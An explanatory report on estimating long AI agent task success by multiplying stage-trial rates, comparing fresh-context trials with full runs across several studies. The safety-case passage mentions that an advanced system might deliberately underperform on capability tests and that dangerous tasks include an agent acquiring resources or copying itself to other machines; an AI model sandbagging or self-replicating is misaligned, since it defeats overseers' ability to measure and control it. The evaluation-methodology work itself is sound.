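# Fresh-context stage trials and accumulated context in long AI agent runs

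## What is a stage trial, and why multiply the results?

A stage trial tests an AI agent on one part of a longer task, starting as though the agent had already completed the earlier parts. To estimate the probability that an agent completes the whole task, evaluators sometimes run stage trials on every part and multiply the success rates. When complete successes are rare, this takes much less testing than running the whole task many times. However, the product can be higher or lower than the agent's real success rate, because the language model that drives the agent receives different information in a stage trial. When an agent reaches the fourth part of a task by itself, the model usually still receives much of the record of what the agent read, tried and got wrong in the first three. In a stage trial, the model typically receives little more than a short description of the situation.

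### Agents, harnesses and context

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and returns the results so the model can choose its next action. Anthropic's engineering article *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

The harness is the program that passes instructions to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The same model may have quite a different success rate in another harness.

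The harness also determines the context, which is the text the model receives at each turn. Its length is usually measured in tokens, the small units into which a language model divides text. For Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. In the simplest arrangement, the context only grows, because the harness adds every action and result to it for the next turn. The maximum length is the context window, which is one million tokens for several current models according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, or roughly 3.5 million characters.

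Long tasks can generate more text than fits in the context, and then the harness has to shorten or drop some of it. Text can also disappear before the context is full. For example, Anthropic's interface can remove the model's reasoning from previous turns once the user sends a new message. This report therefore uses "history" to mean everything the agent has done, thought and observed in a run, whether or not it is still in the context.

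### A task in five stages

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to find a public dataset on a city's air pollution, clean it, fit a model that predicts pollution from the weather, write a short report and publish it on a website. A full run is one attempt at the whole task, starting from the first instruction. The task has five stages, and each ends in a milestone, an intermediate result that the evaluator can check.

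| Stage | Milestone | What must already exist when a trial of this stage begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a dataset | A file with daily pollution and weather readings | Nothing but the instructions |
| 2. Clean it | A table with no duplicate days and consistent units | The raw file |
| 3. Fit a model | A saved model with an error below a set limit on unseen days | The cleaned table |
| 4. Write a report | A document whose numbers agree with the model's output | The cleaned table and the saved model |
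| 5. Publish it | A page that loads at a public address | The finished report |

A good milestone depends on the state of the files and websites, not on what the agent says. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) add in *Benchmarking the Residual* that a stage should end when it meets such a condition, not after an arbitrary number of turns or tool calls.

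Peng and colleagues list four things that an evaluator should declare for each starting point: the state of the environment, the history visible to the agent, the information revealed to it, and the budget for the stage. For a trial of stage 3, the evaluator has to put a cleaned table in the agent's folder. The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent sees any record of the search and the cleaning, how many turns it may use, and whether the instructions mention that the table is already clean. An agent in a full run would have had to establish that for itself. Two evaluators who choose differently could both report "the success rate at stage 3" while measuring different things.

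A stage trial usually starts from a prepared state with a fresh context. In a prepared state, the evaluator has set up the environment to look as if the earlier stages were complete. A fresh context holds only the instructions and a short description of the situation.

### Why evaluators split tasks

The simplest reason to test stages separately is that full runs can take too long to measure a low success rate. If the agent has a 10% chance of passing each of the five stages, it completes the whole task about once in 100,000 full runs. At an hour per run, the first success would take more than eleven years of running time on average. An ordinary test of fifty or a hundred full runs would almost certainly record no successes, and the same would be true for an agent ten times better or worse.

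Because the stage success rates are multiplied, small improvements at each stage can produce a large improvement overall. Raising each of the five rates from 10% to 20% makes completing the task 32 times as likely. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that this effect can make a capability seem to appear suddenly in a new model, when the success rates at each stage had been rising for some time. Stage trials can detect that rise before it is visible in full runs.

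Stage trials also show where an agent fails, which a single success rate for the whole pipeline would hide. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides a real analysis of fly experiments into seven stages, from tracking the animals in video to the final statistical tests. The analysis is much like the air-pollution task but harder. The researchers gave agents the stages one at a time as well as the whole pipeline. On single stages, nearly every attempt at computing features of the flies' behavior passed, but no agent ever passed the tracking of the flies' bodies.

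The remaining reason is safety. A developer may want to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, which *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI systems, calls an inability argument. Performing a task is enough to show that a system has a capability, but showing that it lacks one is harder, because better prompting might bring the capability out and a sufficiently advanced system might deliberately underperform. The guide therefore recommends that developers leave a margin of safety by showing that the system is far from the dangerous capability, for instance by testing it on component tasks, as a stage trial does, and on easier versions of the dangerous task.

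The dangerous tasks include an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure or acquiring resources. Agents rarely complete these tasks, so developers divide them into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) explains. Even if the agent then fails every trial, the results can support an upper bound on the risk, given some further assumptions. A success rate of one in a thousand would make a commercial product for publishing reports useless, but it may be alarming in an agent that could copy itself to other machines.

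### The milestone method

Højmark and colleagues describe the procedure under the name of the milestone method and credit it to Phuong and colleagues, who used it in tests for dangerous capabilities. Write M₁ for passing the first milestone, M₂ for passing the second, and so on up to Mₙ. The probability of completing the task is then

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given that the agent has passed". The evaluator estimates each factor by running trials of that stage and counting successes. (Phuong and colleagues combined the stage results with a Bayesian calculation, which Højmark and colleagues simplified to plain multiplication.) When the factors come from stage trials, the product is a chained estimate. Peng and colleagues give the smallest possible case: an agent that passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time should complete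 both 72% of the time. With five stages at 90% each, the chained estimate for the air-pollution task is 59%.

The product of the stage success rates exactly equals the success rate of full runs if each rate is measured among full runs that passed all the earlier stages. This is true however strongly the early stages affect the later ones, so the stages don't have to be independent. The evaluator assumes independence, or something close to it, when they measure a stage's rate from some other starting point and use it in the product anyway.

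The formula assumes that the agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in order. When the task is to publish a report, this is nearly true of the last milestones but less true of the middle ones. An agent might draft most of the report before it fits the model, or find a published forecast that makes the fitting unnecessary. If such a run ends in a correct page at a public address, most people would count it as a success, but the multiplied result doesn't include it.

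When a test covers many tasks, the evaluator has to multiply the stage pass rates within each task before averaging across tasks, as Peng and colleagues warn. Suppose an agent always passes both stages of one task and always fails both stages of another. It completes half of the tasks, but averaging first gives 50% for each stage and a product of 25%.

### How much testing the method saves

If a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, its chance of completing the task is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1/400. In 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and give the evaluator no information about the second. There is a 78% chance that no run succeeds, which would make the estimated success rate zero.

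If the evaluator instead runs 100 trials of each stage, that makes 200 trials, each covering only part of the task. Each stage should produce around five successes, and the product of the two observed success rates tends to fall much closer to the true value of 1/400, or 0.25%, than the rate observed in 100 full runs. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the true value, is about 9.5 times lower, and the typical error shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.16.

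This is no accident of the numbers. Højmark and colleagues prove that, with the same number of trials at each milestone as there would have been full runs, the product never has the higher variance. Their proof comes down to an inequality,

(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1) ≤ 1/p − 1

where p₁ to pₙ are the success rates of the stages and p is their product. In the example the left side is 19 + 19 = 38 and the right side is 399. (The ratio of the two is 10.5, somewhat more than 9.5, because the proof drops some small terms.) The harder the task, the more the method saves. Engineers have long used a similar technique, subset simulation, to estimate how often a reliable structure or machine will fail: they break one very rare event into a series of less rare ones, each conditional on the last.

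Estimates with low variance are close to each other, but they can all be wrong. The proof assumes that the product of the stage rates equals the true success rate on the task. Suppose the agent passes the second stage 10% of the time from the evaluator's prepared state, but only 5% of the time when it gets there by itself. More trials will then bring the product closer to 1/200, which is twice the true rate.

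### Where a later stage begins

Evaluators usually start a trial of a later stage in one of two ways. The first is to use a solution written by a person. For stage 3 of the air-pollution task, someone on the evaluation team would clean a dataset by hand, and every trial would start from that table. According to Højmark and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues used this method. It is especially useful in practice because it works even when the agent has never passed the earlier stages.

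The other is to start each new trial from the end of one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous stage, picked at random. The agent then starts from a reached state, which is an environment as an agent left it, including any odd column names or half-finished scripts.

Højmark and colleagues used sampled attempts for their own experiments. They ran the agent 100 times up to the first milestone, each time saving the full text of the attempt and the number of messages the agent had left from an allowance of 30. For every trial of the next stage, they picked one of the successful attempts at random, gave the agent its saved text, and let it continue with the remaining messages. These trials therefore had a carried context, meaning one that still holds the history of the earlier stages, and an agent that had wasted messages early on had fewer for later. Because these stage trials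 did not use fresh contexts, a good match between their multiplied results and full runs would be only weak evidence about the more common design, in which the agent starts each stage afresh.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Calling a chained estimate "optimistic" when it comes out too high is ambiguous, because people use these estimates for opposite purposes.

Suppose the chained estimate for the air-pollution task is 59%, but full runs would succeed 40% of the time. A company that relied on the estimate when planning to hand this work to the agent would be too optimistic, and would discover the error when reports were missing. If the five stages belonged to a dangerous task, the same error would make the agent look more dangerous than it is. A developer who relied on the estimate might add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release, but this error would not lead the developer to declare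 a capable model harmless.

The error in the other direction, where the chained estimate is too low, is the dangerous one for a safety claim. If a developer will release a model only when its chance of completing some dangerous task is below 2%, and the chained estimate is 1% while the true rate is 5%, the model passes a test it should have failed. This estimate could be called optimistic, because it makes the release look safe, or pessimistic, because it understates the agent's ability, so it is better to avoid both words.

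An overestimate is a chained estimate above the true success rate of full runs, and an underestimate is one below it. Neither term implies that the agent's success is desirable or undesirable. The true rate is measured with the same model, harness and budget, and counts any valid route to the final result. By that standard, Højmark and colleagues found mostly underestimates in their ten tasks, even with carried context. With few trials, a chained estimate can also be too high or too low by chance. Running more trials corrects that error, but not an error caused by where the stage trials begin.

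## What differs between a stage trial and the same stage in a full run?

An agent's chance of passing a stage depends on the state of the environment and the context when it begins. A stage trial with a prepared state and a fresh context changes both, and either change can raise or lower the success rate.

### Separating the environment from the context

Let qᵢ be the success rate at stage i among full runs that passed all the earlier stages. The product of these rates is the share of full runs that pass every milestone in order. A stage trial measures a different rate, pᵢ. A third rate, rᵢ, connects the two. It is the success rate at stage i when we stop a full run just after it passes stage i − 1, keep all its files, delete the context, and give the agent a short description of stage i.

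| Starting point of stage i | Environment | Context | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage trial | Prepared | Fresh | pᵢ |
| Full run with the context deleted | Reached | Fresh | rᵢ |
| Full run | Reached | Carried | qᵢ |

Each row differs from the one above it in one respect, so the ratio between neighboring rates measures one change at a time:

qᵢ = pᵢ × (rᵢ / pᵢ) × (qᵢ / rᵢ)

The ratio rᵢ / pᵢ is the start-state effect, and qᵢ / rᵢ is the context effect. Both equal 1 at the first stage, where a full run and a stage trial start with the same environment and instructions.

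Suppose that in the air-pollution task the agent passes stage 3, fitting the model, 60% of the time when it starts from the evaluator's table with a fresh context, 40% of the time when it starts from its own cleaned tables with a fresh context, and 50% of the time in full runs. Then the start-state effect is 0.67 (40/60) and the context effect is 1.25 (50/40). The agent's tables are worse than the evaluator's, but the history helps, perhaps because it records what the odd column names mean. Clearing the context before stage 3 would lower the success rate from 50% to 40%. An evaluator who compared only the 60% and 50% rates might wrongly conclude that the long history confuses the agent.

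The effects can also cancel. If the three rates were 60%, 48% and 60%, the stage trial's rate for stage 3 would match the full run's, even though neither effect equals 1. The match might not hold with a different harness or a tidier agent.

To measure the context effect, the evaluator compares starts from reached states, because a carried context describes a particular set of files. If the evaluator pasted a run's history into a prepared state, the agent would look for columns and scripts that were not there.

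### How small effects compound

The true success rate along the milestones equals the chained estimate multiplied by the effect at each stage from stage 2 onward. In the following example, the agent passes each stage trial 60% of the time, but its success rate in full runs falls by five percentage points per stage.

| Stage | Rate in stage trials | Rate in full runs | Product of trial rates so far | Product of full-run rates so far | Overestimate |
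|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | none |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.360 | 0.330 | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.216 | 0.165 | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.130 | 0.074 | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.078 | 0.030 | 2.6 times |

A constant effect also compounds. In a task with ten stages, a combined effect of 0.9 at each of the nine later stages makes the chained estimate about 2.6 times too high, since 0.9⁹ is 0.39. A combined effect of 1.1 makes it about 2.4 times too low. An evaluator could easily miss effects of this size at a single stage, because it takes roughly a thousand trials of each kind to distinguish a 54% success rate from a 60% one by the usual statistical standards.

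Effects above 1 have a limit, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The earlier chained estimate was 59%, from five stages at 90% each. The first stage is the same in a full run, so the true rate along the milestones is at most 90%, about 1.5 times the estimate. If the agent passes each trial only 10% of the time, the estimate is one in 100,000 and the true rate is at most one in ten. The method can therefore underestimate by the largest factor on hard tasks, where developers most want to use it for safety claims. Overestimates have no such limit, because the true rate is zero if one stage always fails from the states the agent reaches in a full run.

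### Only successful runs reach later stages

Runs that reach stage 3 tend to have cleaner histories than the average run, because a run in which the agent misread the instructions or kept repeating a broken command has probably failed already.

Suppose half of all runs start carefully and half start messily. Careful runs pass 80% of the time at stage 2 and 75% at stage 3, while messy runs pass 40% and 30% of the time. Twice as many careful runs as messy ones reach stage 3, so the success rate there in full runs is 60%. An evaluator who tested stage 3 with histories drawn at random from all runs, including those that failed stage 2, would measure 52.5% and overstate the harm from accumulated context.

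For the same reason, a stage's success rate equals qᵢ only if it excludes runs that failed an earlier stage. *EvoNav-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that navigate through changing houses, releases the next stage even if the agent failed the last one, so multiplying its success rates across stages would not give the share of runs that pass them all.

Passing a milestone doesn't guarantee that the agent's work is sound. In the air-pollution task, the agent might attach each day's weather to the next day's pollution. The table would still have consistent units and no duplicate days, so it would pass stage 2, but the agent might then be unable to fit a good model. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes errors of this kind in intermediate tables, partial code edits and plans. Later steps reuse the faulty work as though it were correct, and the final output can be self-consistent but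 wrong. A table that a careful person prepared would probably not contain the error, so the start-state effect would be below 1.

*SEAR* (2026) studies agents that teach themselves to control robots. In one run, an agent had to write its own program to detect whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the program on sixteen attempts, only three of which were failures, and in all three the object had not moved. The program later reported success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time. Because the agent stopped trying once the program reported success, 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The agent had saved the program's result in its memory as a fact, so starting a new session did not remove the error. The run succeeded 4.6% of the time, against 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup. Three runs are too few to blame the faulty program for the whole difference,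 since identical setups in the study often produced very different scores, but the 637 abandoned attempts are direct evidence that it did damage.

Selection can also make the later stages much easier than stage trials suggest. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a hidden factor decides each run. The factor is favorable with a probability of, say, 10%, and then every attempt in the run succeeds. Otherwise, every attempt fails. With two stages, new trials of each succeed 10% of the time, and multiplying these rates gives a chained estimate of 1%. But any run that passes stage 1 has the favorable factor and will also pass stage 2, so the true rate is 10%. With five stages, the estimate would be one in 100,000 and the true rate still one in ten, the largest underestimate possible with those stage rates.

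Real cases will be milder. The hidden factor might be an early choice of software library that makes all later work easier or harder. More trials of each stage would not reveal it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore base their risk bound on the assumption that the agent's success rate at a stage is no higher than in the stage trials, whatever happened earlier in the run, including whatever is in the agent's memory. The stage trials do not test this assumption.

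### How multilevel splitting chooses its starting points

Statisticians had to decide where to start each stage long before anyone tested AI agents. In multilevel splitting, they estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing the path to it into levels and starting each level from states their own simulations have reached. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) traces the method to 1951 work by Kahn and Harris. Physicists used it to calculate how much radiation gets through a shield.

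Suppose a shield has six layers, and one in ten of the particles that enter a layer gets through it. About one particle in a million then passes the whole shield. Splitting works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 particles entering the first layer. About 100 get through. Save the position, direction and energy of each one at that moment.
2. Start 1,000 new simulations from the saved states, using each about ten times. About 100 of these particles get through the second layer. Save their states in turn.
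3. Continue in the same way to the last layer, and multiply the six observed proportions.

This takes 6,000 short simulations. If the physicists instead simulated 6,000 particles from the start, there would be a 99.4% chance that none got through.

The product is an unbiased estimate, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove this one layer at a time. If the saved states have the same distribution as the states in which particles naturally enter a layer, the observed proportion has the right average for that layer, and the particles that get through have the right distribution for the next one. The proof doesn't require the layers to be independent or the saved states to be alike.

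Højmark and colleagues did much the same with agents, resuming each trial from a successful earlier attempt. If an evaluator uses a single prepared state instead of the distribution of states that runs reach, the proof no longer applies.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues also describe a case in which the obvious levels work poorly. Customers pass through two queues in turn, and the simulation estimates how often the second queue overflows before the system empties. The obvious levels are based on the length of the second queue. If the first server is slower, however, overflows usually happen after a long first queue has built up and its customers have moved on to the second. The levels don't measure the first queue, and the saved states mostly have few customers in it. Splitting is still unbiased, but its variance can be even higher than that of ordinary simulation.

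If every simulation of a later level started from a prepared state with the right number of customers in the second queue and none in the first, the estimate would be too low on average, no matter how many simulations were run. A milestone check can have the same weakness if it checks the part of the state that defines progress but not the part that determines what happens next.

The queue example also limits the result by Højmark and colleagues that the milestone method never has a higher variance than full runs. Their proof treats the estimates for different stages as independent, which is reasonable when every trial of a stage begins from the same prepared state, but not when trials continue from the runs that passed the previous stage. If only three runs pass stage 1, every later result depends on those three histories.

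Subset simulation, the engineering technique mentioned earlier, works almost the same way, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) treats the two names as synonyms. An engineer might draw random values for the load on a bridge and the strength of its steel, then calculate how far the bridge bends. The engineer copies the samples that bend it beyond a first limit and uses them to start the next level. Since the same load and strength always give the same result, exact copies would add no information. The engineer therefore makes small random changes to the copies, using rules that preserve the right distribution, and rejects any change that takes a sample back below the limit. Agents usually don't need this step, because the language model chooses its actions partly at random and two copies of a run soon diverge.

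Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to rare, severe responses, but it varies the prompt and does not follow an agent through the stages of a task. The algorithm in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) chooses the levels as it runs, so they don't have to be known in advance. In each round, it discards the samples with the lowest scores, replaces them with copies of the rest and varies the copies. This requires a score that measures partial progress, which a pass-or-fail milestone doesn't provide.

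Splitting also requires at least one attempt to pass a stage before the next can be tested. If the agent passes a stage 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The evaluator then has no reached states from which to start the next stage, and the overall estimate is zero. Testing can continue from a prepared state, but the effect of starting there is unknown.

### What belongs to an agent's state

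To restart a simulated particle, a physicist needs only a few numbers. Restarting an agent exactly as it was takes much more:

- the files, installed software and running programs on its machine
- any accounts, websites or databases that it has changed
- notes that it saved for later use
- the turns, time and money that it has left
- the full context
- any variables in the harness that affect what happens next, such as a token count that triggers a summary

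The model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so they are not on the list. With the same context and settings, the model assigns the same probabilities to its possible next actions.

An evaluator can easily copy a folder, but cannot unsend an email or restore a live website to an earlier state. Even in a simulation, designers choose which parts of the earlier state to carry over. *EvoNav-Bench* starts each stage where the agent stopped and normally preserves the agent's internal state, but it resets the step budget. An agent that wasted most of its steps in one stage therefore starts the next with a full budget, which it would not have in a run with a single shared limit.

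To separate the start-state effect from the context effect, an evaluator needs a rule for what counts as the environment. The simplest rule is to count everything left after replacing the context, including saved notes and the remaining budget. Under this rule, the false verdict in *SEAR* would be part of the start-state effect, because giving the agent a fresh context but keeping its memory would not remove the verdict.

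### When a milestone makes the past irrelevant

A process has the Markov property if its present state contains everything from the past that could help predict its future. An agent's state nearly always has this property if it includes the full context and everything else on the list. Fresh-context trials require the stronger assumption that the environment and a short description are enough to predict what the agent will do, without the history.

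Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, state this as an explicit assumption:

P(later stages | state at the milestone, earlier stages) ≈ P(later stages | state at the milestone)

They use it to train agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation, among other things. They argue that once an agent has picked up an object, its success depends on what it does next and not on how it found the object. They acknowledge that this assumption is only approximate when resources carry over between stages or when time is limited. The household tasks include exceptions. Each task has a limit of 30 steps, so an agent that searches slowly has fewer left, and in tasks that require two objects, an agent looking for the first may happen to see the second.

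Their smaller model completed 91.4% of the household tasks after training with milestones, compared with 72.8% after a standard method that rewarded only the final result. This is good evidence that the training method works but weak evidence that the Markov property holds. An approximation that is right most of the time can still help training, but its errors multiply in a chained estimate.

Some tasks violate the property by design. In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) built series of stages, sometimes eight or more, in which an agent investigates one hidden system, such as a faulty circuit, and commits to an answer at each stage. Lorup accepted a difficulty level only if an ideal solver that used all the evidence succeeded at least 75% of the time and scripted shortcuts succeeded at most 35% of the time. One shortcut was to solve each stage from scratch. An agent that passes a stage therefore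 has both a correct answer and the results of its experiments, which it would otherwise have to repeat within a limited budget.

When a milestone screens off the history, the context effect is certain to equal 1, but the start-state effect can still be below or above 1 because the agent may reach the milestone with worse or better files than the evaluator's. A single prepared state is safe if the chance of passing the next stage is the same from that state as from every state in which the agent reaches the milestone. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a similar ideal for splitting, in which the chance of reaching the next level does not depend on the state in which a simulation enters the current level. They warn that such levels can be extremely difficult or even impossible to find.

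## Do chained estimates match the success rates of full runs?

Few studies have tested the same models both stage by stage and on the whole task. The chained estimates were too high on some tasks, too low on others and sometimes about right. None of them isolates the effect of accumulated context, because none tests a stage both with and without the earlier history, starting from the same states that agents had reached.

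### Ten tasks from 2024

Højmark and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using two models that are now old. They took most of their ten tasks from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, and chose tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before. In one task, the agent calculates how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the distance to the Moon. In another, it searches a series of folders and solves a puzzle in each to find the next. GPT-3.5-turbo attempted four of the tasks and GPT-4o attempted six.

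Each task had 100 full runs and 100 trials per milestone. Both used the same prompt, which told the agent to submit an answer at each milestone. The researchers scored the full runs in two ways. Under the strict score, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone in order. Under the lenient score, a run succeeded if the final answer was correct.

| Task | Milestones | Chained estimate (upper limit) | Full runs, strict score | Full runs, lenient score |
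|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a script twice | 2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a program | 2 | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% |
| Run to the Moon | 2 | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% |
| Folder puzzles | 5 | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 3 | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% |
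| Volumes of freon | 2 | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict score, the full-run rate fell within the estimate's confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. The estimates were 1.7 percentage points too low on average, which could easily be chance. Under the lenient score, all ten estimates were too low, by an average of 13.8 points, and seven intervals did not include the full-run rate. For two of those seven, the Moon and Collatz tasks, the interval's upper limit was within two points of the full-run rate, which could itself be several points off because it came from only 100 runs.

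Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimates to solutions that bypass the milestones. On the freon task, for example, the success rate of the same 100 full runs rises from 58% to 91% when only the final answer counts. In 33 of those runs, the agent got the right answer without submitting the right value at every milestone. This problem comes from the list of milestones, so it would remain even if accumulated context had no effect.

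The good match under the strict score is weak evidence about fresh contexts, because the later trials carried over the history of earlier attempts.

### An estimate that depended on seven solutions

The estimate that failed under the strict score was for the script task. The agent had to change a simple program, run it, and change it again depending on the output. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. When the agent continued from those seven, it almost never passed the second milestone, so the chained estimate was 0.1%, compared with a 1% success rate in full runs. When the researchers repeated the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

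These figures imply that the agent passed the second stage roughly 1% of the time when it started from its own solutions and more than half the time when it started from the human one. The choice of starting point changed the overall estimate about 40-fold. The estimate based on the agent's own solutions was ten times lower than the observed rate in full runs, and the estimate based on the human solution was four times higher.

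The observed rate is uncertain because it comes from one success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 4.3%, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing one success or none, so it is unclear which estimate was closer to the truth. The difference between the two starting points, however, is far too large to be chance.

Starting from the agent's own successes should give the right answer on average, but seven successes are a small sample. If one in seven of the solutions that pass the first milestone is good enough to build on, there is a 34% chance that a sample of seven contains no good ones, and running more trials from the same seven would not help. The confidence interval was too narrow because it treated the 100 second-stage trials as independent, although they all began from those seven histories.

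Starting from a human-written program replaced the agent's poor program and removed the agent's record of writing it. Either change could have helped, so this test also doesn't separate the two effects.

### Continuous work on software

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared separate and continuous work on much larger tasks. They divided the development histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes made by the projects' developers. In the separate trials, an agent started each milestone from the correct code. In the continuous runs, it worked through the milestones in order and built on its own code.

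Scores were above 80% on separate milestones but no higher than 38% in continuous runs. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in the continuous run. An evaluator who predicted continuous scores from the separate trials would have greatly overestimated them.

However, the figures can't be multiplied into a chained estimate because they include partial credit. Each score combines the share of required features that work with a measure of how much existing software the agent avoided breaking. Agents in continuous runs also moved on after milestones they had not fully solved, so the later scores include work that began from failed stages, which the full-run rate qᵢ excludes.

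The agent's code and its history both differed between the two conditions, but several details suggest that the code caused most of the drop in performance. Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, while faults in existing features accumulated. For much of the first half of a run, they also needed fewer turns per milestone than agents that started afresh, with a median as low as 0.83 times as many. The history seems to have saved work at that point because it already contained information about the project. To test this explanation, Deng and colleagues would have needed a third condition, in which an agent with a fresh context took over the faulty code.

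### Stages of a scientific pipeline

The fly-behavior pipeline of Horstmann and colleagues comes closer to separating the causes. The chained estimate and the full-run rate for the whole pipeline agree only because both are zero. No agent ever passed the body-tracking stage in trials of that stage alone, and none of the 12 full runs produced a correct final result. Comparing individual stages is more informative.

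Three stages could be scored without relying on the output of earlier ones: converting the flies' positions to a common coordinate system, locating 21 points on each fly's body, and classifying when a fly was walking. Agents did worse on all three in full runs than in stage trials. On locating body points, where 1.0 is a pass, the average score of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 1.38 to 0.70, and that of Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 1.36 to 0.25.

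Faulty results from earlier stages can't explain these declines, but we can't attribute them to accumulated history alone either. In these full runs, the agent received the instructions for all seven stages at the start and had to divide its effort among them. Claude Code trained its networks for less time than in the single-stage trials. Across the six runs, nearly half of the submitted models for body points and walking did not follow the required file format, although the agents had the same instructions about it in both settings. An agent with a fresh context might make the same mistakes if it received all seven assignments at once.

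The last stage was a set of statistical tests that depended on all the earlier stages. Horstmann and colleagues took the code that agents had written for this stage in full runs and reran it with correct inputs.

| Agent | Single-stage trial | Full run | Full-run code with correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Codex | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

With correct inputs, Claude Code recovered most of its loss and Codex recovered all of its loss. This suggests that the problem at the last stage was mainly the files the agents had produced earlier, not how they wrote the final code. Each figure averages only three trials, so small differences mean little, including Codex's apparent improvement over its single-stage score.

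### Full runs that recover from mistakes

Isolated tests can also make an agent look less capable than it is. *Imaging-101* (2026) tests coding agents on scientific imaging problems, in which a program has to reconstruct an image from measurements. It tests planning and the writing of individual functions separately, and then has agents solve the whole problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, the published percentages work out to the following counts:

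| Isolated tests that the model passed | Full runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Planning and functions | 5 of 7 |
| Planning only | 8 of 22 |
| Functions only | 1 of 6 |
| Neither | 3 of 22 |

If success required passing both isolated tests, the model could solve at most seven of the 57 problems (12%), but it solved 17 (30%). In a full run, the model can review its work and correct a bad plan or a faulty function, so it can solve a problem even if it fails an isolated test. For the two failures in the top row, the plan and the functions were sound, but the complete program also needed consistent variable names and data formats across several files, which the isolated tests don't check.

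Factors other than history may explain part of the difference. The full runs used several cooperating agents, and a single pass or failure is a crude estimate of the model's success rate on an isolated test. Still, the 12 successes outside the top row show why an evaluator shouldn't treat one failed component test as proof that the model can't complete the task.

### Chains of problems in one response

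*R-HORIZON* (2025) calculates a chained estimate, mostly for models that answer without tools. It links mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplies a number needed for the next, and the model must solve them all in a single response. The actual success rate is usually well below the product of the rates on separate problems, and the gap widens as the chain gets longer.

For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of the problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, when it received them one at a time. Raising that rate to the fifth power gives about 51%, but the model solved only 24.6% of the five-problem chains.

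The error can vary greatly even for the same model. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 93.7% of single problems from AIME 2024 and 92.3% from AIME 2025. Raising these rates to the fifth power gives estimates of about 72% and 67% for chains of five problems. The actual rates were 69.2% and 29.2%, so the estimate was close for AIME 2024 but more than twice the actual rate for AIME 2025.

Training can also change the error. The researchers trained a small model, R1-Qwen-7B, on either single problems or linked ones, then tested it on chains of eight problems from another mathematics set.

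| Extra training | Single problems solved | Approximate product for eight | Chains of eight solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Linked pairs | 95.4% | 69% | 21.4% |
| Linked groups of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% |

Training on single problems raised the chained estimate while the actual success rate fell slightly. Training on groups of four problems more than quadrupled the actual rate but barely changed performance on single problems. An evaluator therefore can't measure the estimate's error once and apply the same correction to every later model.

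*h1* (2025) offers an explanation for such gaps. It calls the simple product of step accuracies "overly optimistic" and adds a factor for skills that single problems don't require, such as tracking intermediate values. If this factor declines with chain length, long chains can fail even when the model is nearly perfect at each step.

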